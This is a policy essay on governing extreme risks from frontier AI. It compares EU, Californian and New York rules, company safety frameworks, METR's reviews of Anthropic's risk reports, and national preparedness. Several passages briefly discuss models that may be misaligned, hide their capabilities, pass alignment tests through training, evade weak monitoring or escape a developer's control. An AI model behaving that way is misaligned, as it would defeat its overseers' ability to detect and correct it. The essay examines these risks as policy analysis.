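When *k* is 5 per cent, the safeguards must stop 95 per cent of attempts. When a better model raises *k* to 20 per cent, they must stop 98.75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can't choose its tolerance, capability threshold and safeguards separately, since any two determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few safeguards against the worst risks, so in practice they can adjust only the model's capability. In this example, a company whose safeguards stop at most 95 per cent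 of attempts should not release the better model.

Companies rarely do this calculation. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it. It also cites research showing that companies had an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary promises, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

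### What the European Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they comply.

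Under the safety chapter, a signatory must write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. For every systemic risk it identifies, the company must set acceptance criteria in advance and justify them. These criteria are normally measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must leave a safety margin and may not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. The risks that every signatory must consider include loss of control and help with biological weapons.

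The chapter also sets out a version of the three lines of defence. Executives who run research or products own the risks. Another executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, supports and monitors them and cannot also run those activities. Someone such as a head of internal audit provides assurance, and a committee of the board oversees everyone. This is close to what bank supervisors expect, and much more specific than anything the British government requires of its own departments on extreme risks.

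Companies still choose their own criteria. If a developer sets its tiers too high, the AI Office has to notice and object. To do that, it will need staff who understand the models about as well as the developer does. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### What California and New York require

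California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and describe how it uses national and international standards, which gives voluntary standards some legal weight. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. If the developer changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

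New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed a final version that is much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers replaced a definition based on computing power with one based on revenue and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Davis Polk notes that large developers must publish frameworks and follow them, file disclosures and report safety incidents.

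| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Heaviest duties fall on | developers of models with systemic risk | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Acceptance criteria | must set and justify them | must describe thresholds | must describe thresholds |
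| Internal oversight | roles set out in the Code | company describes its own | company describes its own |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million in Europe and $1 million for a single violation in California. The California fine alone will not deter such a company, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

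New York has one advantage over California, a new office that could in principle make the requirements more specific without waiting for lawmakers. The office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services and will have the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so its staff will know what an effective risk officer does.

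A regulator that can penalise a company for breaking its own framework will struggle to do so if the company wrote the framework loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.

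The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with Congress. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules.

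### What Britain lacks

Britain helped persuade companies to write safety frameworks but has no law that requires them to follow one. A developer does not have to tell a British regulator how much risk it accepts, name an executive responsible for that risk, or report a dangerous incident with its models. The AI Security Institute still needs the companies' agreement to test their models. The AI clause before Parliament is part of a Bill meant to protect essential services, not to regulate how companies develop models.

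Google DeepMind is based in London, but its most specific legal duties on extreme risk come from the EU and California. British people still benefit from these foreign laws, because anyone can read a framework published to comply with California law. But if a model escaped its developer's control, the developer might have to inform the EU's AI Office and California's emergency services, while the British government would have no equivalent right to be told.

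### How the frameworks compare with established practice

The American laws mostly hold companies to their own written commitments, so it matters how much those commitments cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, is the most detailed comparison. The researchers scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. On each criterion, a framework scores 0 if it does not mention the subject, 10 per cent if it barely acknowledges it, 25 per cent if it partly addresses it, and 100 per cent if nothing is missing. One or two researchers did the initial scoring, and others checked it for consistency across companies.

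Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 per cent. Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The last column below shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Area | Best company | Median | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
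| Treating them | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score by copying its competitors' good practices, which are scattered across the industry. Microsoft names senior executives who are responsible for risks, G42 of Abu Dhabi has a management risk committee, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Naver, a South Korean company, tests its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold.

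The gap is widest in governance. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience found in February 2025 that companies' frameworks largely left out risk governance, the arrangements for deciding who owns a risk, who challenges the owner and who checks them both. Ten months later, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50 per cent. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. But its officer both oversees the framework and approves decisions to train and release models, so SaferAI's researchers could not tell whether the job belonged to the first or second line of defence.

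Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest, with a median score of 6 per cent, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do in this area. No company committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

### How much the scores can show

SaferAI chose the criteria and their weights. It derived them from Campos and colleagues' framework, which also came from SaferAI, so a company that manages risk well in some other way would score badly. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third, and disclosed this. The ranking is sensitive to the weights. If governance did not count and the other three areas counted equally, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and G42 would fall to fifth. The highest score, OpenAI's, would still be only 33 per cent. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers what companies do outside their frameworks,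 gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, whereas SaferAI gave them 20 and 21.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers scored documents, not behaviour. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, and a company could score well despite breaking its promises. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. Its draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, including some for hacking that Grok 4 exceeded, but the final version left the thresholds out. ISO's advice to set criteria before measuring the risk is meant to prevent such changes.

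The scores are also going out of date, because they cover Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprints, objects that the new version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The old version scored 50 per cent for its commitment to pause, and no company scored higher. The new version might well score lower on that criterion. But Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks from its models, and outsiders have reviewed parts of them.

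### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, has done several of these reviews. In May 2026 it assessed the part of Anthropic's February report on the automation of research (METR, 2026). Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe in this way, and relied partly on a survey of how people used them. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

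The second review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, set out a long argument in numbered claims, much like an offshore safety case. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. The report also included a review of the assessment written by Claude, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own AI.

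*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion in October. The reviewers could read the internal version of Anthropic's report, including material withheld from the public, but nothing else. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, as Anthropic believed. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented one. That reason will no longer hold if Anthropic's models become capable enough.

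Jurkovic and colleagues could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and called the report "far from adequate" for ruling this out with confidence. They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that were not public, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence would lead an outside reader to believe.

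Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. That is to Anthropic's credit, but even an unused veto makes a favourable review less informative, because readers can't tell whether the company has suppressed any unfavourable ones.

### More access, less public evidence

The terms soon improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and roughly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic kept no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

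With much greater access to internal data, METR published two further documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report.

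METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and could say whether redacted information had been important to those conclusions. The reviewers in October had seen little but could publish their whole opinion. In November they had seen a great deal, most of which they could not show. The November arrangement is probably better at finding problems, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

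Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from advanced AI, thinks this reliance is a problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that the science isn't yet good enough to justify talk of "auditing" AI companies. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. If evaluators publish their evidence and not only their verdict, other researchers can find mistakes and develop better methods.

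An internal auditor would help with some of this, because they could see everything unredacted and check simple matters, such as whether staff ran the promised tests or counted the survey answers correctly. Neither an internal auditor nor METR could prevent a release that the board wanted. Offshore operators can't start until a regulator accepts their safety case, whereas METR gave its opinion of July's models in October. METR also depends on companies to give it access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. No law required these companies, or any others, to take part.

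### Are these standards suited to frontier AI?

Critics object that general risk standards were written for other purposes and mostly produce paperwork. The first objection is largely correct. Ziosi and colleagues find that most AI-specific standards were developed for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, and a standard for a program that sorts job applications is not much help with a model that may be hiding its abilities. The experience of banks and the Nimrod safety case support the objection about paperwork. It applies even to SaferAI's scores, because a company could raise its score from 18 to 54 per cent by copying its competitors' sentences and changing nothing else.

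Campos and colleagues reply that the principles apply to AI even where the detailed standards do not. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by breaking the path to it into steps, and AI developers could do the same for a cyber attack. Campos and colleagues think companies have departed from these norms without giving a clear reason. They also argue that risk management need not slow a company down much. A company can set its risk tolerance, model the possible harms and plan its safeguards before it finishes training a model, leaving only the tests and the search for unexpected dangers for afterwards.

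The method depends on estimates that nobody can make well yet. Campos and colleagues suggest asking panels of experts how much a given test result would raise the chance of an attack, and a company that wanted to release its model could choose its experts accordingly. Still, a stated number gives outsiders something to argue with. One of their illustrations of a risk tolerance is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years that would allow a chance of

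$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

or about 65 per cent, which most people would surely reject. They could not object to a framework that promised only to keep the risk "acceptable".

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of problem that need different solutions, though they do not offer any. In some cases, scientists don't agree on what works, as with methods for detecting whether a model is misaligned. In others, AI companies' habits conflict with established risk management, for example when they judge a model by what competitors have already released. In the rest, people agree on what to do, but companies have not done it.

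The objection is strongest for misalignment testing. If a company has no reliable test for misalignment, a standard that requires one will produce little more than a document. The objection is weak for governance, because a company can name a risk owner, hire an internal auditor or promise not to suppress an evaluator's findings without a scientific breakthrough. SaferAI's results fit this distinction. Taken together, the best existing commitments score 75 per cent in governance but only 39 per cent in the analysis and evaluation of risks. Regulators could reasonably insist on the governance measures now and treat the companies' risk estimates with suspicion until the methods improve.

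## What would leading the world in risk management mean?

The campaign for better management of extreme risks has a clear list of institutions for Britain to build, but no agreed way to tell whether Britain has become a world leader. A country could lead by protecting its people better than others do, or by developing methods that other countries copy. Protecting its own people is what matters for floods, but when risks cross borders, developing methods that others copy matters at least as much, because a well-prepared country can still suffer from a catastrophe that starts elsewhere.

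### The OECD's standard for governments

The closest thing governments have to a shared standard is the *Recommendation of the Council on the Governance of Critical Risks* (2014) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies. The Recommendation defines critical risks as those that matter most to a country because of their likelihood and the national disruption they would cause, such as earthquakes, pandemics and organised crime. It asks governments to write a national strategy, decide who is responsible for each risk, and link forecasting directly to decisions. It also asks them to keep flexible resources for unforeseen crises, which is useful for extreme risks because governments can use those resources without having planned for the specific scenario.

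Ministers described good risk governance as a way of "maintaining or achieving national competitive advantage". This description fits preventing power cuts, since a manufacturer may prefer a country with a reliable electricity supply, but it fits preventing engineered pandemics poorly, because every country benefits when its competitors get better at managing that risk.

The Recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding. In January and February, the OECD (2026) consulted on a version revised partly to take account of Covid-19 and digital technology, but that would not be legally binding either.

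The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks*, which draws on a survey of 34 countries, reports that most have made progress since 2016, but unevenly, and some have gone backwards. OECD researchers had asked governments to pay more attention to emerging risks, yet fewer countries now fund research on them. In 2016, 26 of 36 governments reviewed their policies after a disaster, compared with 15 of 27 in the later survey. Different countries answered each time, which may explain part of the fall.

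Britain's mistake over Covid-19 was common. According to the OECD's *Demonstrating transparency and accountability in risk-related decision making*, 21 of 27 governments had assessed the risk of an influenza pandemic before 2020, but only 7 had assessed the risk of a coronavirus.

Independent scrutiny is just as rare. Only 12 of the 27 governments had any body to hold officials to account for critical risks, and only 4 reported external oversight. Six could summon witnesses to a formal inquiry, and one could fine an agency. If Britain created the statutory auditor that Hallett proposed and ministers refused, it would be ahead of nearly every country in the survey. That would be an inexpensive way to lead, and a fairly meaningful one, since an auditor can find out whether the other arrangements work.

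### How four countries handle emerging risks

The OECD later wrote a separate framework for emerging critical risks, which are new or changing in unfamiliar ways. It has seven steps. A government identifies the risks, assesses them and shares what it learns, looks for gaps in its ability to manage them, recommends improvements, tests them in exercises, writes adaptable plans, and carries out those plans.

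The OECD's *Implementing the Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks* turns these steps into a maturity model, a scale for judging how developed a country's system is. A "nascent" system reacts to problems as they arise. A "progressing" one has some of the measures for a step, and an "established" one has all of them. A "leading" government also measures how well they work, and a "pioneering" one is developing methods that others may use in a few years. The researchers then read documents, sent out a questionnaire and interviewed officials in four countries.

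| Country | Who looks for emerging risks | Exercises for them | What makes ministries act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | National Emergency Management Authority, using reports from many agencies | regular, with several ministries | a cabinet-approved assessment that binds every ministry |
| Korea | a dedicated centre, whose findings a committee reviews twice a year | some, including electric-vehicle fires and crowd disasters | reminders every six months, which ministries may ignore |
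| Ireland | two separate national assessments | no regular ones | lead departments, with no central power to audit them |
| United States | separate agencies, with no single office in charge | none described | attention from senior leaders |

Israel rated highest, at the "leading" level or above on most steps. Its ministries must plan for the official scenarios, including risks that nobody is responsible for. That rule would have helped British departments before Covid-19, when nobody had planned for school closures.

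Yet on 7 October 2023 Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israeli intelligence had obtained an outline of the attack more than a year earlier and dismissed it as beyond Hamas's ability. The attack does not refute the OECD's rating, because the failure was in military intelligence and the OECD was mainly assessing civil emergency planning. But the OECD had praised Israel for joining its military and civilian systems. Even a government with excellent procedures for passing on warnings can fail to believe a crucial one.

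Korea set up its centre after a crowd crush in Seoul's Itaewon district killed 159 people in 2022. Like Britain, it learned from a disaster, but its lessons have sometimes helped with more than a repeat of the same disaster. After an outbreak of MERS in 2015, it made 48 reforms to its epidemic defences, which later worked against Covid-19, a disease that did not exist when the reforms were made. By November 2020 Korea had about 600 testing centres and could run 110,000 tests a day, and it avoided closing businesses or ordering people to stay at home until late that year.

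The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* concluded that exercises for emerging risks are "not widespread". This is a serious gap because officials can practise for an escaped AI system only through exercises, whereas a fire service also gets practice from real fires. The paper also found that all four countries studied were better at identifying risks than at acting on them. An American official explained that leaders may be reluctant to take responsibility for a new risk if it comes without funding.

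A country can climb the maturity model without becoming safer. Much of the evidence came from the officials who run the systems, and the levels describe procedures, not how many people died. The OECD calls the model a starting point for analysis. Britain was not one of the four countries, but the OECD cites its AI risk register, the internal document that hospital managers and MPs cannot read, as an example of ownership and leadership.

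### The American law on catastrophic risk

The United States, unlike Britain, has a law about human extinction. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. The text on GovInfo defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Ord's definition is wider because it includes catastrophes that people survive but never recover from.

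The Act told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess such risks over the next 30 years, and to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. They had to consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and emerging technologies. They also had to plan how to keep civilians alive in a catastrophe and test the plan in an exercise.

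The 30-year period is an improvement on the British five-year one. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics falls in the lowest British likelihood band over five years, but comes to about 1 per cent over 30 years. The risk is the same, but an official would find the larger figure harder to ignore. However, reporting every ten years is far too slow for AI.

A research centre run by RAND wrote *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) at the request of Homeland Security. The report concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising for the next decade. It attributed the increase to human activity, since the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes was steady or falling. It estimated that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years and that an asteroid three kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 10 million.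 For nuclear war this century, it found estimates from negligible to above 80 per cent. It gave no figure for AI, calling the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and finding little evidence or rigorous modelling with which to assess it.

Willis and colleagues chose not to concentrate on probabilities because they expected to have low confidence in any figure for a new or poorly understood risk, even one that experts had produced through a careful procedure. They also thought that putting asteroids and AI on one numerical scale would obscure more than it revealed, because the evidence for each is so different. They preferred to describe how each catastrophe might unfold and look for points where somebody could intervene. For example, even without knowing exactly how likely a severe solar storm is, governments could stockpile large transformers, which take a long time to make, and operators could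 switch off parts of the grid when a warning came.

This is a sensible way to find useful measures, but it doesn't help much with deciding how to fund them. An official dividing $100 million between asteroids and AI has to judge, at least implicitly, how likely each catastrophe is, and if Willis and colleagues won't estimate those likelihoods, someone who knows less will.

Their approach also left a gap on AI. In a table of ways to reduce each risk, they marked response to and recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable" because the possible pathways were too uncertain. A year later Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, published their study of how to prepare for that kind of emergency, although the pathways were still uncertain.

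Despite the law, the United States does not have a settled system for managing risk. OECD researchers found that no single office at Homeland Security was responsible for comprehensive risk assessment. In January 2025, President Trump called for the dissolution of FEMA in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). Members of Congress have since introduced several bills to reform the agency, and the Congressional Research Service was still describing them in July 2026 in *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026). Staff who do not know whether their agency will survive are unlikely to spend much time on rare catastrophes such as supervolcanic eruptions.

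Some newer American proposals try to connect assessment to action. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing produced with the Future of Life Institute, recommends that the government track a few indicators of where AI is going, such as how fast it spreads, how long it can work unaided and how much AI research it does, and tie each one to a decision. For instance, a government might pledge that once a model can do a month of skilled work alone, officials will decide within 30 days whether to require new safeguards.

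That example is invented. The briefing sets no such levels or deadlines, and setting them would be the hard part. But it does suggest a good question for anyone who wants to wait for more evidence about a risk, which is whether the evidence will arrive in time to act on it.

### What Finland and the Netherlands do differently

Finland makes preparedness hard to neglect by funding it largely outside the ordinary state budget. Its National Emergency Supply Agency gets most of its income from a small levy on energy, which goes into a separate fund. The agency keeps at least six months' supply of grain and about five months' supply of imported fuel. A finance minister who wants to cut this year's spending gains little by running down the reserves, whereas a British department can put off buying protective equipment.

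Finns also prepare for war in peacetime. Finland's civil defence shelters have room for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, because the law requires owners to build shelters under large new buildings. Since 1961, politicians, business leaders, editors and officials have attended national defence courses together, so many of the people who would run the country in an emergency already know one another.

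In March 2020 the supply agency could release masks from its stockpile while other governments were scrambling to buy them. But having a stockpile didn't make the agency good at emergency purchasing. It then ordered millions of euros' worth of new masks from dubious suppliers, the first batch turned out to be unfit for hospitals, and the agency's head resigned.

The Netherlands has set an acceptance criterion for flood risk in law, which no country has done for engineered pandemics or AI. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, Dutch experts began calculating how high the dikes should be by comparing the cost of raising them with the damage this would prevent. Under rules in force since 2017, by 2050 nobody living behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. This is ten times stricter than the HSE's limit for the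 British public. The standard is stricter still where a flood could kill many people at once or do great economic damage.

The law would have little effect without money and someone to chase progress. Every year, a Delta Commissioner proposes a work programme to the government, which Parliament receives with the budget, and a dedicated fund provides more than £1 billion. The Dutch also ask a network of research institutes to write their national risk assessment, so the ministries responsible for the risks are not the only ones scoring them. Some of these institutes belong to the government, so they are less independent than they sound.

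Dutch engineers have long records of water levels and know a good deal about how dikes fail. A legal limit on the chance of an engineered pandemic would be impossible to check. A government could, however, set a limit on something it can test, such as how far a new virus may spread before the authorities notice it. If infections double every three days, detecting a virus when 1 person in 10,000 has it instead of 1 in 1,000 would give the country

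$$3 \times \log_2 10 \approx 10 \text{ days}$$

of extra warning. Officials could test their surveillance by secretly adding harmless genetic material to samples and seeing whether laboratories found it. A country that passed such a law, and published the results when it failed, would have a better claim to lead than one with a long strategy.

### Did the best-prepared countries do better against Covid-19?

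In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index with researchers from the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index scored 195 countries on 140 questions covering topics such as laboratories, emergency plans and hospitals. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second, with 77.9. The average was 40.2. In February 2020 President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the United States was prepared.

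More than 1.1 million Americans then died of Covid-19. New Zealand, which had ranked 35th, had almost no excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) in the first three years of the pandemic.

Aitken and colleagues, in *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (2020), found that countries with higher scores on the index had reported more cases and deaths. In 2022 a team writing in the *Lancet* compared 177 countries and, after adjusting for age and other factors, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and, especially, one another. The team estimated that the world might have had 40 per cent fewer infections if trust between people had been at least as high everywhere as in Denmark, assuming that trust caused the lower infection rates.

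Defenders of the index have two statistical replies, and both have some force. The first is that countries with older populations tend to be rich and have high scores, but they also have more deaths from the same number of infections. Suppose the virus kills 0.1 per cent of infected people under 65 and 5 per cent of those over 65. If a fifth of a country's people are over 65, about 1.08 per cent of those infected will die. If only 4 per cent are over 65, about 0.3 per cent will die, so the older country's death rate is more than three and a half times as high.

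The other reply is that prepared countries count deaths more completely, so a country with few laboratories can appear less badly affected than it was. India had officially recorded about 480,000 Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2021, whereas the World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths there.

Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in a 2023 paper in *BMJ Global Health* by using excess deaths instead of reported ones and comparing each country's toll with the toll expected from its age structure. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Some of the team had worked on the index, which is a reason for some caution, and high-scoring countries also tend to be rich and well governed, which could itself save lives. Even so, the corrected comparison is plainly better than one based on raw death counts, and the early studies that seemed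 to show preparation doing harm were probably misleading.

Even after the correction, the United States did much worse than its score predicted. Jennifer Nuzzo, who helped to lead work on the index, and Jorge Ledesma argued in a 2023 article that America had failed to use much of what it had. The index measured whether a country had laboratories and plans, and could not predict whether a president would follow the plans. That defence is fair but convenient, since anyone could explain away a bad result by blaming politicians. It is more convincing here because the index had already shown some of the weaknesses, ranking the United States 175th for access to healthcare. Good results for laboratories hid that weakness in the overall score.

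So the index seems to measure something real, but its ranking was a poor guide to which of the top countries would cope. Any ranking of countries on extreme risks would have the same problem, and it would be worse for AI, because no event comparable to a pandemic has yet shown which scores are wrong. A government would learn more about its readiness from its lowest scores than from its rank.

### Leading on a technology that others build

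Most frontier AI comes from American and Chinese companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. If 95 per cent of the risk from frontier AI came from systems built abroad, perfect regulation of British development could remove at most 5 per cent of the total. British diplomacy that persuaded other countries to cut their share by a tenth would remove 9.5 per cent. These figures are made up, but under almost any plausible assumptions, Britain's influence abroad matters more than its rules at home.

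The incentives to lead are poor, though. Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's people, so a Treasury that counts only British lives will ignore more than 99 per cent of the lives saved by preventing a global catastrophe. Every other finance ministry can reason the same way. Some country has to go first for reasons other than narrow national benefit, and a rich one with a good civil service is a reasonable candidate.

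Britain has set an international standard for a new technology before. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made that law in 1990, and about a dozen other countries adopted the same limit. It was easy to copy because it was a single number that anyone could check. It also held back little research, since for decades nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. A limit on frontier AI would cost companies a lot of money immediately, so other governments would need a stronger reason to copy it than Britain's example.

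Britain's record on AI is partly encouraging. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, it persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. Its AI Safety Institute was one of the first of its kind, and the United States, Japan, Singapore and others copied it, which is leadership in the second sense. But that leadership was fragile. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the next big summit, in Paris, and both countries later removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

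Setting standards through trade is harder for Britain than for the European Union, whose market has more than six times as many people. A company might withdraw a model from Britain rather than change how it builds the model for everyone. Britain can offer expertise instead, and governments without their own testing institute have good reason to want results from one that works. Britain can provide those results only if companies keep giving its institute access to their models.

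The UK will have an obvious chance to lead in risk management when it chairs the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. When it chaired the smaller G7 in 2021, it launched the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of the discovery of a pandemic threat. The first Covid-19 vaccine approved by a major Western regulator took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Nobody has yet had to meet the target in a real pandemic, but an international secretariat reports on progress towards it every year. A specific target with regular reporting is much better than a general declaration that pandemics are serious.

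The G20 is harder to lead. It works by consensus, its members include the United States, China and Russia, and the United States boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg. A binding agreement on AI in a single year seems very unlikely.

A joint exercise is more realistic. OECD researchers found that international co-operation was among the least developed and least practised parts of crisis management, and exercises for emerging risks are rare even within countries. Britain could invite a few willing governments, cloud companies and developers to rehearse an incident in which AI agents spread across borders, like the ones in the hospital example. They would find out whom to call at a weekend, whether that person could legally disconnect a customer, and how many hours the process took. Britain could publish that figure and repeat the exercise a year later to see whether it had fallen.

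## Can risk management keep pace with AI, or must development stop first?

If Britain repeated such an exercise a year later, the AI agents in it could be far more capable than those in the first. Every step of risk management takes time, and critics of the approach argue that frontier AI is advancing too quickly to leave enough. They also think the tests are becoming less reliable, in which case officials could reach the wrong answer even if they worked faster. Some conclude that development has to stop until these problems are solved.

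### How far AI moves between assessments

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. If the trend held, the growth would be

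$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10 \text{ times in a year}, \qquad 2^{24/3.6} \approx 100 \text{ times in two years}.$$

The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, they would manage tasks of about 270 hours in a year (nearly seven working weeks) and about 2,700 hours in two years (well over a year of full-time work). Governments take much longer than 3.6 months to do most things.

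| Process | Time taken | Growth in task length if the trend held |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from first signature to enforcement | about 1 year | 10 times |
| Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, since its introduction | nearly 13 months, not yet law | 12 times |
| EU duties, from their start to the deadline for older models | 2 years | 100 times |
| Britain's Chronic Risks Analysis, between editions | up to 4 years | 10,000 times |
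| American report on catastrophic risk, between editions | 10 years | 10 billion times |

The formula is unsuitable for forecasting ten years ahead, and the trend is less certain than the formula suggests. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In its original data, covering 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks AI could handle doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3 times a year. Nor does a tenfold increase in task length always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Handling tasks ten times as long therefore does not make a model ten times as capable or dangerous.

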